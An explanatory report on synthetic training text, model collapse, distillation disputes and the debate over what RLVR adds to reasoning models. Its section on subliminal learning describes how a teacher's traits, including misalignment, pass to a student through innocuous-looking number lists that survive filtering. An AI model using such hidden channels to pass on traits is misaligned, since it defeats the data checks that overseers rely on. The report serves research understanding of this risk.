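Later reports describe larger amounts of model-written text but often don't separate it from other text. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity Large model. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages, 1 trillion was multilingual text and 800 billion was code. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mixture. If every generated token entered that mixture once, models wrote about 40% of it, but the report doesn't give the share.

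NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second. Because these figures combine the two kinds of text, they don't establish a minimum for the synthetic share. They also exclude model-written text in other categories, such as legal questions and instruction-style examples.

Other developers reuse this material, so a single rewriting project can shape several companies' models. According to *Motif 3* (2026), NVIDIA's public datasets supplied about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion tokens. Soofi S took most of its English web text from the same collection and some of its German text from Pleias's SYNTH.

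### Experiments with mixtures

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to find out when synthetic text helps. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering, and Mistral 7B wrote the synthetic text. They measured each model's loss, its average prediction error, on human-written text such as books, academic papers and Wikipedia.

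| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article-style rewrites | No real advantage over web text | Better than web text; one third and two thirds work about equally well | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | No real advantage over web text | Better than web text; one third and two thirds work about equally well | About 50% in small runs, about 30% in larger ones |
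| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | One third beats web text after about 20 billion tokens; two thirds is worse than web text | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

With large amounts of training text, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Part of this gain may come from comparing against unfiltered web text, since rewriting also cleans up messy pages.

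Rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful as training text than those from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain and did worse on article-style rewrites.

To estimate what would happen beyond 200 billion tokens, Kang and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss L of a 1-billion-parameter model after D tokens:

L(D) = B / D^β + E

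B and β describe how quickly the loss falls, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how much text of that kind the model trained on. A similar formula that also included model size gave the lowest E for a mixture with one third article-style rewrites, and the highest for web text alone. Textbooks alone therefore had a lower E than web text, even though models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse. This makes the estimates of E much less certain than the measured results.

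*BeyondWeb* (2025) tested larger models on questions instead of measuring loss. DatologyAI, which wrote the paper and sells data curation, trained the models on 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text. The table shows the models' average accuracy on 14 tests.

| Synthetic part of the mixture | 1B parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3B parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8B parameters, 180 billion tokens |
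|---|---|---|---|
| None, web text only | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia, generated textbooks and stories | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| NVIDIA's rewrites in several formats | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| DatologyAI's own rewrites | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

After 23.2 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with DatologyAI's rewrites matched the final score of the model trained on web text alone, reaching that score 7.7 times as fast.

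The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting method. DatologyAI started from a carefully selected set of web pages, while the question-and-answer rewrites came from a lightly curated one. Cosmopedia holds about 27 billion tokens, so training the 1-billion-parameter model must have taken about fifteen passes through it.

Some kinds of synthetic text also worsened certain abilities. At 8 billion parameters, question-and-answer rewrites lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, from 65.7% to 64.3%. They also slightly lowered scores on three other tests of everyday knowledge and elementary science. Training on data in a single style improved results early on, but the gains later levelled off. In the longest runs, which used the 1-billion-parameter model, models trained on the other synthetic datasets began to lose ground, while the one trained on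 DatologyAI's more varied dataset kept improving.

Smaller experiments in the same paper suggest why rewriting helps. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. Two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text gave an average accuracy of 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with simple summaries of the same text raised this to 46.7%, close to the 47.1% from Cosmopedia, which a much larger model wrote. Making text more compact may therefore explain much of the benefit of generated textbooks. DatologyAI's full method reached 50.4%.

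*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found the best results with a much higher share of synthetic text, between 60% and 80%. The score rose from 13.8 for the baseline to 16.8, and every share from 10% to 90% gave some gain. Kang and colleagues' optimum of about 30% may be lower because they measured predictions of ordinary human writing, where text written as lessons or questions helps less. The 2026 paper still concludes that original web text is essential for common sense and variety of language. The team released 486 billion tokens of rephrased text, called FinePhrase.

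### Model collapse

All these experiments cover one round, in which an existing model writes text and a new model learns from it. Shumailov and colleagues studied repeated rounds in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). They trained OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on a set of Wikipedia articles and had it generate a replacement for the whole set. They trained the next model on the replacement, had that model generate another, and so on.

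Later models became worse at predicting the real articles, and their output became repetitive and strange. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round.

Chance alone can remove rare material. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A sample of 1,000 generated documents will omit the fact about 37% of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. When that happens, the next model can't learn the fact from that sample, and neither can any later one. Each model's errors and tendencies also pass into the next dataset.

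Dohmatob and colleagues made a stronger claim. In their experiments with a 124-million-parameter model and simple stories, even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a single round. Kang and colleagues, who discuss this claim, saw no such decline with rephrased text in much larger runs, though their results for textbooks partly fit the prediction. They did not test repeated rounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied to the work on repeated rounds in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They changed one condition by adding each model's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simplified mathematical model, linear regression, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first's. With accumulation, the error is at most

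1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's after n generations. For the tenth model this is about 1.55, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly, getting worse with replacement but not with accumulation. The real stories were only a tenth of the data by the tenth generation, but they never disappeared. The total amount of data also grew each time, however. A developer with a fixed training budget would use less of the original text in each round, which would weaken the protection.

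A verifier can also prevent collapse. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues had models generate many answers to mathematical problems and many summaries of news articles, then trained new models only on selected outputs. Good selection prevented collapse, even when the verifier was imperfect. STaR and DeepSeek's 600,000 selected solutions also rely on selection, in which a stored answer or a test supplies information that the model's own output lacks.

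The dispute therefore comes down to whether information from outside the model keeps entering the data. Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment cuts it off after the first round, while retained human text, source pages for rephrasing and reliable checks all supply it. Current practice is closer to accumulation, since developers still train on web snapshots more than ten years old. A milder loss of variety is still possible. NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3 models to generate much of its recent synthetic text, and other developers now train on that text too, so all their models may pick up the same habits and mistakes.

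### Machine-written text on the public web

The Pew Research Center study that found signs of AI writing on one page in ten in July 2026 also measured the change over time, using 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots since January 2021. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the detector flagged about 1% of pages, most of them probably by mistake. In the 2026 samples, it flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org addresses and about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses.

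The share is much higher among new pages than in the whole crawl, because a crawl also collects old pages. In the July 2026 sample, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and they may not be typical. However, Dolezal and colleagues, whose study is cited in Pew's methodology, used different data and also found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites.

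The estimate is higher for articles alone. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the company Graphite ran three AI detectors on 55,400 articles and lists from Common Crawl. The share of new articles written mainly by AI reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It has stayed at about half since early 2025.

A fresh crawl therefore mixes human and machine writing, and most pages have no reliable label showing who wrote them.

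Removing the machine-written pages afterwards is difficult. Pew compared its detector with a commercial version from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages, mostly ones that neither flagged. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61. This is enough to measure a trend, but a filter based on either detector would discard some human writing and keep some machine writing. Many pages also mix human and machine writing.

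Web snapshots from before late 2022 contain very little text from chatbots, but they don't cover later events. Motif 3's corpus includes material collected up to March 2026. Developers who want to give a model recent knowledge from the web have to accept some machine-written text.

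## Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, deliberately rather than because a crawler happened to pick them up. To distil reasoning, the developer gives the teacher many problems with known answers, discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token.

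RLVR can use the same problems, but it gives the model much less to learn from. Suppose a small model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. In a group of sixteen rollouts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.16%, so all sixteen would almost always get a reward of zero, and the model would not be updated. In distillation, the model gets a complete solution, often thousands of tokens long. Training raises the probability of every token in it, including steps that the model would almost never have written.

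However, the student gets no solutions to problems that the teacher can't solve, and a filter that checks only final answers keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, which it had trained on the examples collected for R1's third stage. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number of examples as 804,745. Mathematics and programming make up three quarters of them and, because the solutions are long, 92% of the tokens. The average mathematics example has 6,094 tokens.

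DeepSeek checked solutions with simple rules where it could. Otherwise, it had DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1, compare the answer with the stored one. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The company describes the examples as generated with R1, but the reasoning came from an intermediate version, and some of the general examples came from DeepSeek-V3's training set.

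DeepSeek trained the six students only to imitate these examples. The table compares them with R1, GPT-4o and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead.

| Model | Training for reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B parameters | Distillation | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
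| Qwen, 7B | Distillation | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8B | Distillation | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14B | Distillation | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32B | Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70B | Distillation | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1, 671B | R1's full four stages | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
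| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | None of this kind | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The most direct comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. DeepSeek trained one with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and the other by distillation. The distilled model scored 26 points higher on the AIME and 17 points higher in programming, but less than three points higher on MATH-500, where both models scored above 90%.

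This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek had the examples only because it had already run reinforcement learning on a model about twenty times as large. Distillation passed on the benefits of that training with little compute, but DeepSeek notes that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Small models have also struggled to learn by trial and error. In DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the rollouts grew longer and more repetitive without real gain on the AIME. Reinforcement learning worked better on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, which reached 22.3% on that test. The distilled model of the same size, built on a newer Qwen model, scored 55.5%.

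Distillation can also work with far fewer examples, at least for a narrow skill. SWE-smith's larger model, for example, learned from only 500 successful software repairs.

### From one generation to the next

A successful rollout is text that a developer can save, publish or sell. When another model trains on it, the result of the first model's trial and error becomes ordinary training text. Such text can even be used in pre-training. For example, NVIDIA had a Qwen reasoning model answer graduate-level questions for Nemotron 3 Nano's pre-training corpus.

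Suppose a developer takes the problem about the remainder of 7 to the power of 100 from a mathematics forum and uses it to train model A with RLVR. Another company trains model B on A's solutions. A student asks B the same question and posts its explanation on a blog without saying where it came from. A third company's crawler then collects the post as training data for model C.

| Model | How it meets the solution | What its developer can record | What the record no longer shows |
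|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes sixteen attempts, of which the verifier accepts six; the developer saves one | The forum page, the stored answer and the verifier | Which web pages taught A the arithmetic it used |
| B | Learns to imitate the saved solution | The dataset's name and, if its publisher states it, model A | The forum page, unless the dataset lists it |
| C | Reads the blog post in pre-training | The blog's address and the date of the crawl | Models A and B, the verifier and the forum |

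Some information is lost as soon as A trains on its first corpus, because developers can't normally trace an answer back to particular web pages. Someone with access to both companies' files could still trace the solution from B to A, but the blog post breaks that link. C's developer can correctly list the post as a public web page without knowing that a model wrote it.

Something similar happened with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1. DeepSeek trained it only on web pages and e-books, added no synthetic data, and describes the text used in the last part of pre-training as "naturally occurring". Yet DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

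Such text could also have made R1's reinforcement learning easier, since the base model's training data already included a good deal of worked reasoning. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for the experiment above partly for this reason. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1, so its training data can't have included o1's reasoning. It could still have included answers from earlier chatbots.

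An older model can influence a newer one without writing any of its training text. While preparing R1's first examples, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that don't publish their tests. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek checked these inputs against correct and incorrect human submissions, and kept the tests that distinguished the two. V2.5's role would not appear in a list of the training text.

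### Traits passed through unrelated data

Knowing which model wrote a text can matter even if the text looks harmless. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
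2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats more often than before. Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's number lists gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*, a summary of the version published in Nature in April 2026.

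The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Zur and colleagues suggest that this is because training that makes some tokens more probable also makes certain unrelated tokens more probable. If the instruction about cats slightly changes which digits the teacher writes, an identical student may learn to match those digits through a change that also makes "cat" more likely. In a different model, the same digits would probably be linked to other words.

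Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal lies in tokens where the teacher and student would make different predictions. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect disappeared. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues say the mechanism is still unclear and note that a favourite animal or tree is a very simple trait.

Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than Cloud's team had, but also found it fragile. Both groups trained open models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set. The size of that set depends on a setting called the rank. One Qwen model used the word "wolf" in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it used the word in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of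 the model's parameters.

The system prompt mattered just as much. When the researchers trained and tested the student with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, "wolf" appeared in up to 97.9% of answers. When they tested the same student with Qwen's usual system prompt, the figure fell below 1%.

These results suggest that subliminal learning matters little when a developer distils one company's model into another's, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama. Within a company, teacher and student often share a starting point. In R1's third stage, for example, DeepSeek retrained the same base model it had developed the teacher from. Training all the parameters may prevent the effect even then, but Nief and colleagues showed this only for small open models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose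 how that service changes a model.

### Distillation without permission

Developers in the United States and China treat distillation as a normal method, and companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI has accused Chinese developers of this since early 2025, and Anthropic has since published more detailed allegations.

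In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of the alleged uses went beyond collecting answers to imitate. For example, Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

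Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes allegations against seven companies. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Collecting worked reasoning to train Qwen models |
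| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Sending customers' requests to Claude and saving some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Sending customers' requests to Claude and collecting its reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Cleaning up reasoning, grading answers and writing tasks |
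| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Turning its users' conversations into training data |
| SenseTime | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Training on purchased transcripts |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Running a resale service to collect exchanges |

If these accounts are right, customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi wrote some of the requests in the resulting training data, Claude wrote the answers, and Moonshot saved both. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that Claude was answering, and thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. Some of the requests contained names, email addresses and confidential company data. SenseTime got its transcripts from vendors, after other companies had logged people's exchanges with Claude in their applications and sold them.

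In the same month, three US agencies made similar accusations against six developers. Their joint cybersecurity advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of the developers' model development. Its account of R1 can't be correct as written. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three came out after R1, and the last two after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used some of the listed models for later versions.

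Anthropic bases its attributions on account data, network infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't inspect most of this evidence. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much any model improved. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Large gains from collections of this size are plausible, given the results of the models distilled from R1, which were trained on about 800,000 examples.

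China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "self-reliance and strength", the Associated Press reported (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

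Some American companies train on Chinese models' outputs. NVIDIA, for example, uses outputs from Qwen models that Alibaba released for anyone to download. Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. DeepSeek's published denials concern R1 and OpenAI's models, so they don't address the later allegations about Claude.

Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions. The commerce ministry replied that the US accusations had no legal basis. Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, although some of the alleged conduct, such as using stolen payment cards, would be illegal whatever its purpose.

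Anthropic made Claude harder to distil during 2026. It built classifiers to detect and block suspected distillation, and required stronger verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts. Customers whose accounts show signs of abuse may also have to prove their identity. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training because it leaves out many of the steps a student model would imitate. Anthropic also introduced "preserved thinking" with the model Fable 5.1, which stops new API accounts from altering the earlier instructions, tools or messages that Claude's reasoning was based on.

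The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. A customer whom a company wrongly suspected would also receive altered answers, with no obvious sign that anything had changed.

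## How much reinforcement learning adds to what web text taught

RLVR can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, so researchers disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or mainly makes a model more reliable at what it already learned from its corpus. If it mainly improves reliability, most of a reasoning model's skill still comes from web text, however many rollouts it trains on.

What reinforcement learning adds is hard to separate from what web text taught, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. With enough attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. A more useful test is whether the base model can find a solution within a realistic number of attempts.

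### Success within many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is average accuracy. Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. Before RLVR, the model solves the easy one in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. After RLVR, it solves the easy one in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one.

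| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 30% | 2% | 16% | 42% | 55% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning nearly triples accuracy on a single attempt. With eight or more attempts, however, the original model does better because it still solves the hard problem occasionally.

Researchers don't know p, so they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, the estimate for pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

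### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR version did.

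Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model had one for 23 of its 25. The results in programming were similar, even though a guess is unlikely to pass every test.

The base model also gave a high probability to solutions that the RLVR model had written, but this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR's gains stay within the limits of the base model. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

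*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of crossover in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics.

| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, base model | MATH-500, after GRPO | AIME 2025, base model | AIME 2025, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
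| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

On the thirty-problem AIME, the last gap amounts to two problems.

Chen and colleagues trace the decline to the choice of tasks. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, and the true success rate is also one in eight, the model is already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the training set, average pass@1 on two other mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

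The total number of problems a model can solve may also fall even as it solves some new ones. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. Chance may explain part of this, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence of new successes in a separate experiment. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, making those failures less likely, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

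### Longer training and stricter tests

ProRL suggests that earlier experiments may have covered too few subjects and stopped too soon. It reports new patterns of reasoning after much longer training on a broader set of tasks, along with some losses in pass@k.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-tested nine public RLVR models, including ProRL's model and four that Yue and colleagues had used as main evidence. Only one crossover met the statistical standard, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for multiple tests.

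The limit on answer length also affected the results. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ProRL's starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 2.0% for the model after ProRL training. Unfinished attempts count as wrong, so a short limit can make RLVR look more effective than it is.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. ProRL's model did fall behind its starting model, at some point between 12 and 63 attempts. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model did so too, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss within 128 attempts. Long training therefore didn't prevent the crossover in ProRL's case, but the crossover is not universal either. (The starting models here had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they were not base models in the strict sense.)

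The effect also varied sharply between equally difficult problems. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Training made most hard problems easier. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer.

In a more controlled experiment, Yang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in four ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained by imitation stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

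Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to the measure itself. Pass@k gives credit for any correct final answer, even one that a model reached through a mistake. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which also requires valid reasoning. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the model's written working.)

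They also explain how RLVR can improve reasoning that the verifier never reads. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions to a problem are valid. Of these, 90% reach the right answer, as do 30% of the flawed ones. The average reward is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

In a large group, GRPO gives valid solutions an average advantage of about +0.97 and flawed ones about −0.24. A flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets about +1.18, so training can reinforce individual mistakes even though it favours valid reasoning on average.

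Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the solutions and checked some of its verdicts by hand, though it could still make mistakes. By their measure, a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model beat its base model for every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics, but Wen and colleagues' objection explains the programming results less well because guessing is much harder there.

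### A few decisions and many steps

Changing an answer at only a few points can greatly improve accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 120 AIME problems. At each token, they compared the base model's first choice with that of the same model after RLVR. They used the RLVR model's token if the two differed and otherwise let the base model continue alone.

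| Method | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of RLVR's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Base model, with RLVR's token at about 4% of positions | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RLVR model | 19.32% | 100% |

The base model wrote about 96% of the tokens in the combined answers, so it evidently had most of the knowledge they required. But the few borrowed tokens changed the text that followed, and the answers became nearly twice as long. The base model could not have made these choices alone, since accuracy reached only 14.74% when Zhang and colleagues used its own first choices at the same positions. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the gain either.

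The combination also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model. RLVR's better decisions can therefore be partly separated from its loss of variety.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by improving the simple steps that a model combines into complex solutions. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, it solves the problem in about 0.0014% of attempts and has a 0.4% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 7.7% of attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 256. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability, since each step has only become more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

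Research on agents, which act over many turns, gives some support to this view. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, an agent built on the model GLM 4.5 Air scored higher with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. But many of the crossovers in mathematics appeared only after more than sixteen attempts, so this result doesn't rule out a crossover at a higher number of attempts.

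*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of activity inside the model, that had no measurable link with reasoning early in RLVR but a clear one by the end. The paper describes them as behaviours that RLVR appears to build from scratch. This suggests that training did more than strengthen existing features, but it doesn't show how many more problems the model could solve as a result.

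### Training on one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used RLVR on a single problem to raise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems gave the same score. One problem could hardly teach a model mathematics from the beginning, so the model had probably learned much of it before RLVR.

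One of the problems they tried concerned the pressure of wind on a sail. The base model could already do most of the steps and struggled only with the last, calculating the cube root of 2,048. The stored answer was 12.8, although the correct value is about 12.7. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so the problem can hardly have helped by teaching it the right answer.

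Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but scores on other problems kept improving long afterwards. Each step used 1,024 rollouts, so the model generated more than a million texts from "one example" over the whole run. Late in training, its answers to the repeated problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to other problems stayed readable.

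Part of the improvement from single-example training came from putting answers in the expected format. Wang and colleagues also raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points without rewarding correctness, by training the model only to make its output more varied. But single-example training also worked on a small Llama model, and *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one mathematics problem could improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. A single problem doesn't contain all that knowledge, so most of it must have been in the model already.

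### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reward had to be correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways and measured the change in its MATH-500 score from a starting point of 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in earlier attempts | 27.1 |
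| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: half of all attempts, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model differed in often writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before RLVR, its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with such code and 28.0% on answers without it. RLVR raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more, even when rewards were random or wrong.

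Random rewards should raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect to GRPO's clipping limit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the bias in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with a token that starts at a probability of 85%.

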